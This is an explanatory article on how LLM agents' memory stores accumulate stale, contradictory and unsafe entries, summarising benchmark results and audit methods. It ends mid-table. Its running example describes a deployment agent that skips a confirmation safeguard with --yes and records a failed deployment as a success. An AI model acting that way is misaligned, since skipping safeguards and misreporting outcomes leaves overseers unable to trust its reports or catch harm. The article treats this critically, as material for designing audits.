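# Stale, contradictory and unsafe entries in the memory of LLM agents, and how the write-back of outcomes can be audited

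## How agents store, retrieve and rewrite memories

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues the text it receives. An LLM agent is a program that uses such a model to choose the steps of a task. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as web search or shell commands. It runs each tool the model selects, adds the result to the text, and prompts the model for the next step until the task ends. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how agents fail, defines them as programs that reason and plan for themselves "rather than merely executing predefined steps".

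An agent without added memory starts every task from nothing. Its model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change between tasks, and its context window, the text the model can read at once, is empty again when the next task begins. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) see this as convenient for designers, who need to check only the current prompt and tool calls because nothing from earlier tasks can influence them. But the agent also has to repeat work. If it spends an hour today working out why a test server rejects its login, it will spend another hour on the same problem tomorrow.

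Many agents keep a store, a collection of entries outside the model that persists between tasks. Each entry is a fact, a record of a past task, a lesson or a rule. Engineers could instead train the model further on the agent's past tasks, but *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is expensive, can damage the model's general abilities, and requires access to weights that the owners of many leading models keep private. Another advantage of a text store is that a person can read and correct it.

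A longer context window does not remove the need for a separate memory. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mem0* that even windows of millions of tokens (word fragments) only delay the problem, because months of conversation will exceed any window. The one remark that matters, such as a user's mention of being vegetarian, may also be hard to find among hours of talk about programming.

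### The memory cycle

The example from here on is an agent that installs new versions of an online shop's software on the shop's servers. Someone types a request to deploy version 2.9 to production. Before the agent acts, its program searches the store for entries that resemble the task and places a few of them in the model's context. This step is called retrieval. The model reads the entries along with the request, and acts. When the run ends, a verifier decides whether it succeeded. The verifier may be a unit test, a check on the state of the servers, a person or another model. Finally, the agent records the outcome in the store, as a new entry or as a change to an old one. This step is called write-back, and what the agent records can be retrieved when it is asked to deploy version 2.10.

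*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a nearly minimal version of the cycle for agents that browse websites and repair software. The store starts empty. After each web task, the agent's own model reads the request, the actions and the final state of the page, and labels the run a success or a failure without a correct answer to compare it with. The model is then prompted to extract at most three entries about why the run worked or what to avoid next time. The program adds these entries to the store and deletes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues kept this step simple on purpose, so that the effect of the entries would not be mixed with the effect of a more complex method for organizing them.

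To find out whether a memory store helps, researchers compare the agent with a no-memory baseline, which is the same agent running the same tasks without any retrieved entries. The comparison matters because retrieval determines only what the model reads. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) point out in *The Compliance Trap* that a model may ignore a useful entry, follow it too literally, or apply it again after the situation has changed. A bad result therefore does not by itself prove that an entry was bad.

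### Kinds of entry

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) sorts memory by purpose. Factual memory holds what the agent knows, experiential memory helps it improve, and working memory holds temporary notes for the current task. Working memory is kept in the context window, not in the memory store.

Facts and observations are the simplest entries. In *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulated village whose inhabitants are LLM agents, the program writes each event an agent perceives into a "memory stream" with a time stamp. One record is "The refrigerator is empty", which will be out of date once someone fills the refrigerator. The model also periodically draws broader conclusions from recent records, such as that one villager is dedicated to his research, and the program stores each conclusion with pointers to the records behind it. These pointers are an early example of provenance,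 the recorded link from an entry to the message, document or run it came from.

A past run is an entry that records each action an agent took. Zhao and colleagues had their agent practise on training tasks, kept the successful runs, and showed the most similar ones to the model as worked examples on new tasks. The model also distilled general rules from the same practice, and it could add rules, edit them, or vote them up and down. The program retrieved only a few past runs but put the full list of rules into every prompt, so a bad rule in such a design affects every task.

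Lessons come from a particular attempt, often a failed one. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short account of what should have gone differently. The actor reads that account before it tries again. The memory usually holds one to three of these accounts. Ouyang and colleagues carried lessons over from one task to others. They stored each lesson as a title, a one-sentence description and content, and told the model to leave out the names of particular websites so that the advice would apply to other sites.

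A skill is an entry that the agent can execute. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave an agent in the video game Minecraft a library of small programs, such as one for crafting a stone shovel. A program was added to the library once a second instance of the model judged that it had completed its task. Skills now have a common file format, a folder with instructions and optional scripts, but people still write most of them by hand (*EvoSkill*, 2026). An error in a skill can do more damage than an error in a stored fact, because the skill runs as written, whereas the model can weigh a doubtful fact against other evidence.

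### Retrieval by similarity

Most stores find entries by meaning. A separate model, the embedding model, turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The program computes a vector **e** for each entry in advance and a vector **q** for the current task, and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them:

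similarity(**q**, **e**) = (**q** · **e**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**e**‖)

It then sorts the entries by this number and takes the *k* highest, the "top *k*". *Voyager* takes five skills at a time and embeds a description of each skill's program. *ReasoningBank* by default takes the entries from the single most similar past task. It embeds the request that started each earlier run, so it retrieves a lesson when the lesson's original task looks like the present one, whatever the lesson is about.

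*Generative Agents* combines similarity with an importance rating and a recency value. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the program creates the record. The recency value shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the last retrieval, so a record keeps about 43% of it after a week of game time without a retrieval. The program rescales all three numbers to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up, but none of them measures whether the record is still true. Each retrieval resets the recency value, so an old record that is retrieved often counts as recent.

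### Operations on the store

Suppose the deployment agent's store contains the entry "The production database runs PostgreSQL 14", and the company upgrades to version 16 in June. The agent, or the program around it, can respond with five operations.

| Operation | Effect on the store | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Append | Adds a new entry and leaves the old one alone | "Runs 14" and "runs 16" side by side |
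| Overwrite | Replaces the text of the old entry | "Runs 16", with no trace of 14 |
| Invalidate | Marks the old entry as no longer valid, but keeps it | "Runs 16", and a marked record that it ran 14 until June |
| Delete | Removes the old entry | Nothing about the version until someone writes a new entry |
| Consolidate | Merges several entries into one | "Upgraded from 14 to 16 in June; nightly backups continue" |

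The upgrade is a case of supersession, in which a newer value replaces an older one as the authoritative value. Appending the new value does not record that it replaces the old one. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat and Mansour, 2026) gives the example of a store with two entries on a project, "Deadline: March 15" and "Deadline UPDATED: April 20", where a question about the deadline may retrieve the March date. If retrieval returns both the current and the outdated version of a fact, the outdated version contaminates the model's context.

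Overwriting avoids the duplicate but causes what Orogat and Mansour call the loss of the evidence chain, so nobody can later find out what the agent believed in May, or why. Invalidation keeps the history. Revocation is invalidation in which the program also removes the entry from retrieval and archives it for inspection. Some products overwrite or delete entries, others invalidate them, and Chhikara and colleagues offer a version of each. Ding and colleagues found that summaries and other copies made from an entry tend to survive its deletion.

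In many current systems, the model itself chooses how to change its memory. *Uni-Mem* (2026) gives it tools to search, create, update and delete, and reserves the update tool for correcting or superseding the same stored fact. A prompt in *DyadMem* (2026) permits deletion only when newer material supersedes, corrects, contradicts or absorbs an entry, or when someone has explicitly asked the agent to forget it. The model must judge whether these conditions are met, and it can be wrong. In an example from *AtomMem* (2026), a model finds two entries that conflict over the name of a woman's partner and deletes the older one because the other is more recent. This is a sensible guess, but if the newer entry rests on a misreading, the deletion removes both the correct name and the evidence of a conflict.

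### Four defects in one store

By the end of June the deployment agent's store contains these five entries.

1. "The production database runs PostgreSQL 14." The agent noted this in March, correctly.
2. "Change the database tables before switching customers to the new version." An engineer's instruction.
3. "Switch customers to the new version before changing the database tables." Another engineer's instruction.
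4. "The deploy script's confirmation question is a formality. Skip it with the --yes option." The agent's own tip, from the deployment of version 2.8.
5. "Deployed version 2.8 on 12 May: success." The script reported no error, but the new servers crashed on starting and customers stayed on the old version.

Entry 1 is stale because it was correct when it was written, but the world has since changed. Entries 2 and 3 are contradictory because an agent cannot follow both, or they cannot both be true, in the same situation. Entry 4 is unsafe because an agent that follows it takes a harmful action or removes a safeguard against one. Entry 5 is a wrongly recorded outcome, which means that write-back stored a result that did not occur or a lesson that the result does not support.

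Staleness and contradiction are separate faults, which Zhou and colleagues list as "outdated memory" and "knowledge conflict". The entry on PostgreSQL 14 can be wrong even if every other entry in the store agrees with it. The two engineers' instructions may both be right today, since teams often add new columns to a database before a switch and remove old ones after it. The instructions clash only because neither entry includes the condition under which it applies. *Data Agents* (2026) lists changed preferences, corrected facts and contradictory experiences as sources of conflict in a store, but only some of these leave behind an entry that was once true and no longer is.

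One entry can have several defects. Relying on entry 1, the agent picks the backup program for version 14, which cannot copy a version 16 database. If the agent carries on, it changes the tables with no backup, so the stale entry is also unsafe. If the agent then appends "The production database runs PostgreSQL 16", entry 1 also contradicts the new entry. The tip about the confirmation question has two defects as well. On 12 May that question would have listed the servers that had failed to start. The agent skipped it, recorded a success, and concluded that skipping was harmless. Deleting the false record of success would leave the tip in place.

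A blocking entry is an instruction to the agent, or to a guard that watches it, not to take some action. These entries can cause errors too, such as stopping a safe deployment.

These faults are all in the store, but the model itself can also be wrong. For example, it may have learned in training that PostgreSQL 15 is the newest version. Repairing the store cannot remove that belief, because no entry contains it, although a correct entry may override it. Chen and colleagues treat conflicts between retrieved text and a model's internal knowledge as a separate line of research. Forgetting is a different problem, because the information is missing. In Orogat and Mansour's example, a store that discards entries by age loses the project deadline but keeps a note about lunch preferences, so the agent answers that it does not know the deadline. An agent with a stale entry gives an answer and has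 no particular reason to doubt it.

### Why the store needs an audit

An audit checks whether an entry is supported, current and safe, or whether a recorded outcome is true, using evidence outside the entry. For the deployment agent, such evidence is readily available. A query to the database returns its version number, the script's source code shows what the confirmation question protects, and the servers' status pages show which version they run. The two engineers can explain which order they meant, and when. Having the model reread "Deployed version 2.8: success" and judge whether it sounds right would not count as an audit, because the entry reads the same whether it is true or false.

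Ding and colleagues distinguish an agent's memory store from a fixed body of documents that people have selected and the model only reads. Either can go out of date, but an agent with write-back fills its store from its own observations and actions, and no editor checks its conclusions before the next task. In the design of Ouyang and colleagues, one model performs the task, grades it, writes the lesson and later reads the lesson back. If it misjudges a run, no later step is certain to reveal the mistake. Shinn and colleagues acknowledged this dependence on self-evaluation as a disadvantage of their method, and expected it to ease as models improved. Better models do make fewer such mistakes, but even a more capable grader cannot detect a crashed server that appears nowhere in the record of the run.

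Research has so far focused more on filling memory stores than on checking them. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieval and 200 with writing, compared with 88 on auditing and 87 on validating entries before use. These topic counts are little evidence of quality, but the imbalance affects audits. To find out why the agent skipped the confirmation question, an auditor needs the link from the tip to the run of 12 May, which the program has to save when the agent writes the tip. Without that link, the auditor has only the wording of the tip.

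## Outdated facts and why retrieval returns them

Every stored fact has a valid time, which is the period during which it is true in the world, and a recording time, which is the moment the agent writes it into the store. The deployment agent recorded "The production database runs PostgreSQL 14" in March. If the company installed version 14 two years earlier and upgraded on 10 June, the fact's valid time runs from that installation to 10 June.

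Write *s* and *u* for the start and end of the valid time, and *r* for the recording time. The entry is stale at time *t* if

*s* ≤ *r* < *u* ≤ *t*

This definition excludes some entries that people loosely call stale. If the agent had copied the version number from an old manual on 20 June, the entry would have been false from the start rather than stale. "The database ran PostgreSQL 14 in May" can never go stale, because it includes its own date. Age alone doesn't show whether an entry is stale. A company's address may still be current after ten years, while a record of who is logged in may be out of date after ten minutes.

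If nobody tells the agent about the upgrade until 24 June, the entry is stale for two weeks while nothing in the store conflicts with it. Checking the entry's source does not reveal the problem, because the database did report version 14 in March. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines staleness as a relation between a memory's content and the current record on the same matter, not as a property of the link to its source, so an auditor has to look for a later record.

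### Why the old version matches the question

Suppose a store contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later year, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Someone asks which team Sagan, a racing cyclist, plays for now. Both sentences match the question equally well, because it mentions Sagan and playing for a team but does not name a team. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, calls such a question value-agnostic. The word "now" does not help, since neither sentence includes a date.

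A simplified version of the model behind Murshed's artificial test data makes the point exactly. Let **k** be a vector of length 1 for the subject and relation (Sagan, plays for), let **v** be a vector of length 1 for the value (the team), and let *g* be the weight of the value in the sentence. The sentence's vector is **k** + *g***v**, and the question's vector is **k**. If **v** is at right angles to **k**, the similarity is

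**k** · (**k** + *g***v**) / ‖**k** + *g***v**‖ = 1 / √(1 + *g*²)

The team no longer affects the score, so it is the same for every version. With real embeddings, one version will score slightly higher, but the difference depends on how the team's name happens to relate to the question's wording, not on which contract is in force.

StaleBench measures the effect on 892 facts from Wikidata, a public database that gives the years in which each value held. The facts cover nine relations, such as sports teams, employers and heads of government, and each changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. A program turns every value into a sentence and adds the sentences to a store in time order, keeping the year as separate data. Each fact is then tested with one question. Murshed tuned the methods on 424 facts and reported results on the other 468, whose histories make up 995 sentences.

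Plain similarity search ranked an outdated version of a fact first on 53.0% of the questions and the current version first on 46.4%. Keyword search did worse, ranking an outdated version first on 59.2%. The questions named subjects about which the facts had changed, and none of the questions was written to mislead.

The obvious fix is to take the two sentences most similar to the question and put the one with the later year first. This raised the share of questions with the current version on top to 92.5%. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, the share was only 53.3%, because the newest version was often not among the two candidates. The fix also doesn't remove old versions, so on 97.4% of the questions the top five results still included one alongside the current version.

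### Contamination

To test whether such contamination matters, Murshed gave the top five sentences to a second model (the reader), which had to answer from them. The experiment used full names throughout and tested two readers, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6.

| Method | Current version first | Both versions in top five | Qwen correct | GLM correct | Qwen correct, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
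| Similarity | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% |
| Similarity, then sort by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% |
| Match by name, keep all versions | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% |
| Match by name, keep only the newest | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% |

Sorting by date made the current version come first twice as often, yet Qwen's accuracy fell by 22.9 points. The two methods in the bottom rows both look up the subject's name and put its newest sentence first. They returned the same first sentence on all 468 questions, so a test of only the top result would have scored them as equal. They differ only in the other four results, because one keeps old versions and the other overwrites them. Keeping the old versions lowered Qwen's accuracy by 65.6 points and GLM's by 29.5.

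This finding applies mainly when the sentences are undated. When the prompt showed the year of each sentence (last column), the gap between the two name-matching methods disappeared for Qwen and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM. Without dates, the readers had failed to work out which of two sentences was newer. Qwen partly went by position, since reversing the order of the same five sentences turned the 22.9-point loss from date sorting into a 13.9-point gain. Printing a date next to each entry is therefore an easy and effective repair if the store keeps accurate dates.

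Models can still return an outdated fact when the entries are labelled by order. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. When the statements were the new fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the obsolete version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 errors across the two models were the obsolete answer. The new facts are invented, for example that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and many of the old ones are true, so the models' training may explain some of these errors. That explanation fits StaleBench less well, since Qwen2.5-14B could answer only 8.8% of its questions without retrieved text.

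All four readers are small or dated by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models would probably be affected less, since the larger Qwen model in the second experiment made far fewer errors than the smaller one. However, the effect was in the same direction for every reader.

A store can get a low contamination score by deleting every version of a fact, but then it can't answer questions about that fact. Murshed therefore always reports the score together with the share of questions for which retrieval returns the current version.

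### Recognising that two sentences concern the same fact

Overwriting keeps outdated facts out of retrieval only if the program detects that a new sentence updates an existing entry. Replacing the old value is then simple. On a test of plain fact updates in *TEPA* (2026), keeping the latest value for each fact gave 89.0% correct answers, while appending every value gave 58.3%. On tasks where the right behaviour had reversed, leaving stale entries in retrieval was worse than having no memory.

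StaleBench's original sentences each repeat the subject's full name, which makes it easy to recognise a known fact. But people introduce Marcelo Ebrard by his full name once and then call him Ebrard. Murshed therefore reran the test with a short form of the name in every later sentence where one existed. The table shows how often the current version of a fact came first under different ways of recognising a known fact.

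| How the program recognises a known fact | Full names | Shortened names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a list of names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| A language model (GLM-4.6) decides | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Approximate spelling match with the list | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of names and their short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| The test supplies the right match | 97.9% | 82.7% |

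Exact matching fails because "Ebrard" does not match the listed name "Marcelo Ebrard", so the program stores the new sentence as a new fact and keeps the old one. The language model also left duplicates. It was given the four most similar entries and asked to choose the one that stated the same fact, if any did. The right entry was among the four 86.1% of the time, but the model often failed to merge, and it left 52.4% of facts spread over several entries. It did not have the list of names that most of the other methods used, so the comparison with spelling-based matching is not fair, but the result does show how a model performs when it is simply asked to decide.

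Even perfect recognition reaches only 82.7% with shortened names. The store then holds one current sentence per fact, but that sentence may use "Ebrard" where the question uses "Marcelo Ebrard", and similarity search misses it. Running the name matcher on both the question and the incoming sentence raised the approximate spelling match from 71.4% to 83.1%, and the list that includes short forms from 77.6% to 91.2%. These gains depend on a list that covers the subjects people ask about. No spelling matcher will connect VR46 with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, and the benchmark does not test pronouns.

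A program can also make the opposite mistake and merge two different facts. If it then overwrites the old entry, it destroys a correct one. Marking the old entry invalid instead makes the mistake reversible. In StaleBench, this gave the same accuracy as overwriting when recognition was good, but the store was about twice the size.

Sorting by date relies on valid time, while overwriting relies on recording time, because whatever arrives last replaces what was there. When Murshed shuffled the dates, date sorting fell from 92.5% to 48.4% and overwriting with exact names stayed at 97.2%. When the sentences arrived in random order, overwriting fell to 47.2% and date sorting did not change. In a milder and more realistic case, where the outdated report arrived after the current one for a quarter of the facts, overwriting scored 72.9%. Contamination stayed at zero, so for those facts the reader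 saw only the outdated value and no sign of a conflict. Overwriting only when the incoming date is newer solves this problem, but it fails when the dates are wrong.

### What four memory systems do with an update

Murshed also tested four memory systems on 150 of the facts. Developers use three of them, and Murshed rebuilt the fourth from its published description. Each system has an update mechanism, and each failed at a different point.

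In version 0.1.118 of Mem0, by Chhikara and colleagues, a model compares each new statement with similar entries and chooses whether to add, update or delete an entry, or do nothing. In version 2.0.11 the same call only adds entries. Given the two sentences about Sagan, the older release kept the current team and the newer one kept both, with the old team first. But with Qwen as its model, the older release sometimes recorded an update without rewriting the text, so the entry's label pointed to the new statement while its text still gave the old value. It returned the current version first on 91.3% of questions when judged by its labels, and on 57.3% when judged by its text.

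Graphiti, a store that links facts in a graph, marks an old fact as invalid when a new one contradicts it. It did so for 157 of 179 replaced facts. But its default search does not use these marks, and it ranked the current fact first on only 34.7% of questions, less often than plain similarity search did. When Murshed changed the search to rank valid facts first, that figure rose to 83.3%, and the reader model's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

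LangMem updates entries in place, and its results depend on the model that writes the updates. Qwen mostly replaced old values with new ones, while GLM, the more capable model, merged them into short histories that named both. GLM's entries were more complete, but the reader's accuracy was 61.3% with them and 83.3% with Qwen's.

When a new statement arrives, ERASE retrieves the five nearest entries, and a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM making the decisions, the reader answered 98.0% of questions correctly, the best result of the four. With Qwen, ERASE also deleted facts about people whom the new statement did not mention, and retrieval returned no version of 13.3% of facts. Shortened names worsened ERASE's results too, because the outdated entry was often not among the five retrieved.

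The evidence here is thin, with one main reader and few facts, and it describes particular releases. Anyone auditing a store is therefore better off testing the installed version with two conflicting statements. Even if the documentation mentions an update step, the step may not run, or retrieval may not use its result.

### Changes that nobody states

In StaleBench the newer sentence gives the new value, but often nobody states it. For example, a user tells an assistant that they love their ten-mile bicycle ride to the office, and months later complains that a doctor wants their leg in a cast for another six weeks. The second remark mentions neither cycling nor commuting, yet the assistant should stop making plans that assume the user cycles to work.

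Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. It has two conditions. An earlier message supports a belief *b*, and a later message *m* implies, given ordinary knowledge of the world *K*, that *b* no longer holds:

*m* ⊨<sub>*K*</sub> ¬*b*

No message after the first, including *m*, states outright that *b* is out of date. In a Type I conflict, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a Type II, or propagated, conflict, the later message changes one attribute, and that change affects another. The broken leg is an example, since a change in health invalidates a belief about travel.

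The benchmark asks about each conflict in three ways, and the cycling case shows how they differ.

- State resolution asks directly whether the user still cycles to the office. A good answer says that this is probably no longer so, because of the cast.
- Premise resistance asks for a new scenic cycling route to work tomorrow, "since the user enjoys" the ride. A good answer rejects the assumption.
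- Implicit policy adaptation has the user ask how best to get to a meeting at the office tomorrow. The question mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg, and a good answer suggests something like a taxi.

Similarity search is poorly suited to the last two. The request for a cycling route resembles the old memory and not the new one, and the question about the meeting resembles neither very closely. *Keep It InMind* (2026) measured this second difficulty on 125 tasks. A standard embedding search found the needed memory 92.0% of the time when the question asked for it directly, but 0.8% when the question depended on it indirectly. With the memory already in its context, GPT-5-mini applied it correctly in 84.0% of the tasks. So for such questions, the answering model can infer that a cast rules out cycling, but it runs only after retrieval has finished.

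The example also shows why deleting the entry is a poor response. Only the belief that the user can cycle this month is outdated. They probably still enjoy cycling, and they may cycle to work again when the cast comes off.

STALE contains 400 such scenarios, half of each type, with three questions each. Models wrote them and experts reviewed them. Each pair of messages sits among 50 chat sessions totalling about 150,000 tokens. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, answering 55.2% of the questions correctly when given the entire history. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. On Type I conflicts, Gemini identified the outdated belief 92.0% of the time when asked directly, but rejected the false premise only 30.0% of the time. On Type II conflicts, the figures were 69.0% and 14.0%. So a model can identify a belief as outdated and still go along with a request that assumes it.

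Adding a memory system helped little. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% alone and 17.8% with LightMem, the best of the existing systems. On questions with a false premise, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 99.0% of those cases. The trouble began earlier, at write-back. When the new message arrived, the old entry was among LightMem's three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these old entries for an update.

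Results on other models are scattered. icedreamc's repository *STALE and CUP-Mem*, which holds the benchmark's code, adds Claude Opus 4.6 at 28.3% and still lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as the best plain model. In September, *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Type II scenarios to a team of agents in which one leaves and later returns. When the returning agent's old memories got no special treatment, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3%, Qwen3.5-122B 28.3% and DeepSeek-v4-flash 22.1%. These scores are not comparable with the original ones, where Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46.0% on Type II. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on a related problem. It found that models without an instruction to look for conflicts tend to follow the latest request even when it clashes with earlier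 requirements. None of these models is among the strongest of December 2026, so the 55.2% from that spring is weak evidence of what current models can do.

What the scenarios require is also somewhat unclear. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot. The benchmark treats this as showing that the user has moved away, but they might be on holiday. A careful assistant would ask, and the grading partly allows for that, since an answer to the direct question passes if it recognises that the old belief may no longer hold.

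Chao and colleagues' remedy, CUPMem, checks for outdated entries when it writes to memory. When a session ends, a model extracts what has changed about the user. The program then collects old entries from the same area of the user's life and from other areas the change might affect. After an injury, for example, it checks entries about commuting. The model marks each old entry as keep, stale, replaced or unknown, and answers may treat only active entries as current. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

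The gain came mostly from direct questions and false premises. On everyday requests such as the trip to the meeting, CUPMem scored 32.0% for Type I and 43.0% for Type II, below Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the raw history. CUPMem also needs a fixed list of life areas, which suits a personal assistant better than an agent that maintains servers. Xiong and colleagues check memories only when an agent is about to reuse them, by having a model judge whether later events have undermined them. This raised DeepSeek's score from 22.1% to 54.4%. On a smaller sample with Qwen, CUPMem was more accurate (80.6% against 58.9%) but used about four times as many tokens.

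### Following the dependencies

CUPMem searches for affected entries by topic. If the store records which entries depend on which others, a program can follow those links instead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, revive the truth maintenance systems of 1970s AI, which withdrew a conclusion once its justification failed.

PACMI keeps entries in a graph with two kinds of link, "supports" and "used by". Suppose the deployment agent's store contains this chain.

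1. "The production database runs PostgreSQL 14" supports
2. "The version 14 backup program can copy the production database", which is used by
3. "Decision: run the version 14 backup program before each deployment."

When news of the upgrade arrives, a model compares it with the stored entries and finds that it updates the entry about the database version. PACMI marks that entry as superseded. The program then follows the links from it, marking entries that a changed entry supports as "needs verification" and decisions that used a changed entry as "historical only". If several paths reach the same entry, the program applies the stronger mark. An entry saying that the test database runs PostgreSQL 14 stays active because no link connects it to the superseded entry. Invalidating by similarity could wrongly mark it as outdated, since the two entries have almost identical wording.

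The program deletes nothing. Each mark raises or lowers an entry's retrieval score for questions about the present and has the opposite effect for questions about the past. A separate check looks for questions that assume a superseded fact and adds a correction to the prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases, each with three questions: one about the present, one about the past, and one with an outdated premise. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative. The whole difference came from the questions with an outdated premise. A method that had a model rewrite entries in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because rewriting had erased the earlier values.

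Wang and colleagues state three assumptions that limit the result. The benchmark supplies the links, so PACMI does not have to discover them. Every case has the same structure, with one new fact, six old entries and a chain of two links. The correct marks follow mechanically from that structure, so PACMI's perfect score for marking affected entries confirms only that the program follows its own rules. The spreading may have contributed little to the answers. Without it, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). With six old entries and room for five results, the new fact usually reached the answering model anyway. Removing the premise check caused far more errors, 50 on the 100 questions that assumed something outdated.

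Finding the links is harder. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, describes a system for this called StateGraph. It looks for pairs of entries that might be linked and asks a model whether one would still hold if the other no longer did and everything else stayed the same. Two entries can concern the same meeting without depending on each other, and a plan can depend on a flight even if the two entries share no words. Before StateGraph invalidates an entry, it also checks for other support. If an engineer has since confirmed that the backup program works with version 16, the entry about the program can stay. Marking every linked entry as stale instead raised the rate of wrongly invalidated entries from 5.2% to 25.0%.

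StateGraph recovered the true links with an F1 score of 61.7%, which reflects both how many of the true links it found and how many of its links were real. It still identified affected entries better than a rebuilt CUPMem, and its lead grew with the length of the chain, from 6.9 points at one step to 26.0 at three or more. Those figures come from 50 cases that the researchers wrote, with only 10 in the longest group. On the STALE benchmark, which they did not write, the two systems scored about the same, at 52.0% and 51.7%.

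## Outdated experience that does worse than no memory

An entry that describes how to do something can become wrong when the tool it describes changes. Suppose the deployment agent's store contains "To take a server out of service, call drain_server with wait: 30", which the agent wrote after a successful run. The 30 meant seconds then, but in a later release of the tool it means minutes, and the tool still accepts the call. The entry still accurately records a call that worked, but an agent that follows it now will set the wrong wait. Ding and colleagues warn that agents can replay a skill in this way after its goal or surroundings have changed.

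An outdated procedure is harder to check than an outdated fact. One query can show whether a database still runs PostgreSQL 14, but a procedure depends on many details that its text rarely lists. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) separates the operational details in a stored skill, such as the name of a field or a required software version, from incidental ones, such as a comment or a link to a tutorial, which can change without affecting the skill. A procedure is outdated if it worked when the agent stored it but now fails because an operational detail has changed.

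### When memory does harm

An outdated entry does no damage if the agent never retrieves it, or retrieves it and ignores it. *TEPA* turns this into a condition. Let ξ be the probability that retrieval returns a stale entry, and η the probability that the agent follows it once retrieved. Let *b* be the gain in success rate that the still-valid entries bring over the no-memory baseline. Memory then does worse than no memory if

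ξη > *b*

With only valid entries, the agent's success rate would be *b* higher than the baseline. The stale entries turn a share ξη of all tasks from successes into failures, so the net change in the success rate is *b* − ξη.

Suppose the deployment agent succeeds on 60% of tasks without memory and on 75% with valid entries only, so that *b* = 0.15. If retrieval returns a stale entry on 40% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, the loss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and success falls to 55%, five percentage points below the baseline. If the agent followed stale entries from the same store only a quarter of the time, the loss would be 0.10 and success would be 65%, five points above the baseline.

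The calculation assumes that each stale entry the agent follows makes a task fail that would otherwise have succeeded. If some of those tasks would have failed anyway, the loss is smaller. The more general version in *TEPA* accounts for this by multiplying ξη by an additional factor.

*TEPA* also defines a memory pollution index, which compares the success rate with memory, *S*<sub>mem</sub>, to the baseline rate, *S*<sub>none</sub>:

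index = (*S*<sub>none</sub> − *S*<sub>mem</sub>) / *S*<sub>none</sub>

A positive index means that memory lowers the agent's success rate. If the agent succeeds 55% of the time with memory and 60% of the time with an empty store, the index is 0.08, so memory has reduced its successes by 8%.

### Tools that change without an error

Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the release histories of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. By the latest release, developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools.

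An error message would alert the agent to a change, but many services don't send one. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) sent malformed requests to live commercial services. All 111 requests that broke a rule published in a form software can check produced an error. Of the 61 that broke a rule given only in a written description, 44 got a normal-looking response that was empty or answered a different question. In a smaller check, four of five services ignored a parameter they did not recognise. The study tested only services offered through a gateway run by a company the researchers are affiliated with, so the rates may not hold for services in general.

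Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested how useful an agent's experience is after such a silent change. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. One version of the calendar expects the participants of a meeting in a field called "attendees", and the other in "guests". In the task list, priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. Real software also differs in such details. Python's standard weekday function numbers Monday as 0, while JavaScript's numbers Sunday as 0. In the test tools, a request written for the wrong version gets the same "accepted" response as a correct one. If the agent fills in "attendees" when the calendar expects "guests", the calendar saves the meeting without participants.

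The experiment has three arms. Agents with valid experience first complete a similar task on the current version, agents with outdated experience complete it on the other version, and agents without experience start with the final task. A run counts only if the earlier task succeeded, so all experience was correct when the agent gained it. In every arm, the agent can search the current documentation and look up what the service has stored.

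| Documentation and change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete; a number changes its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
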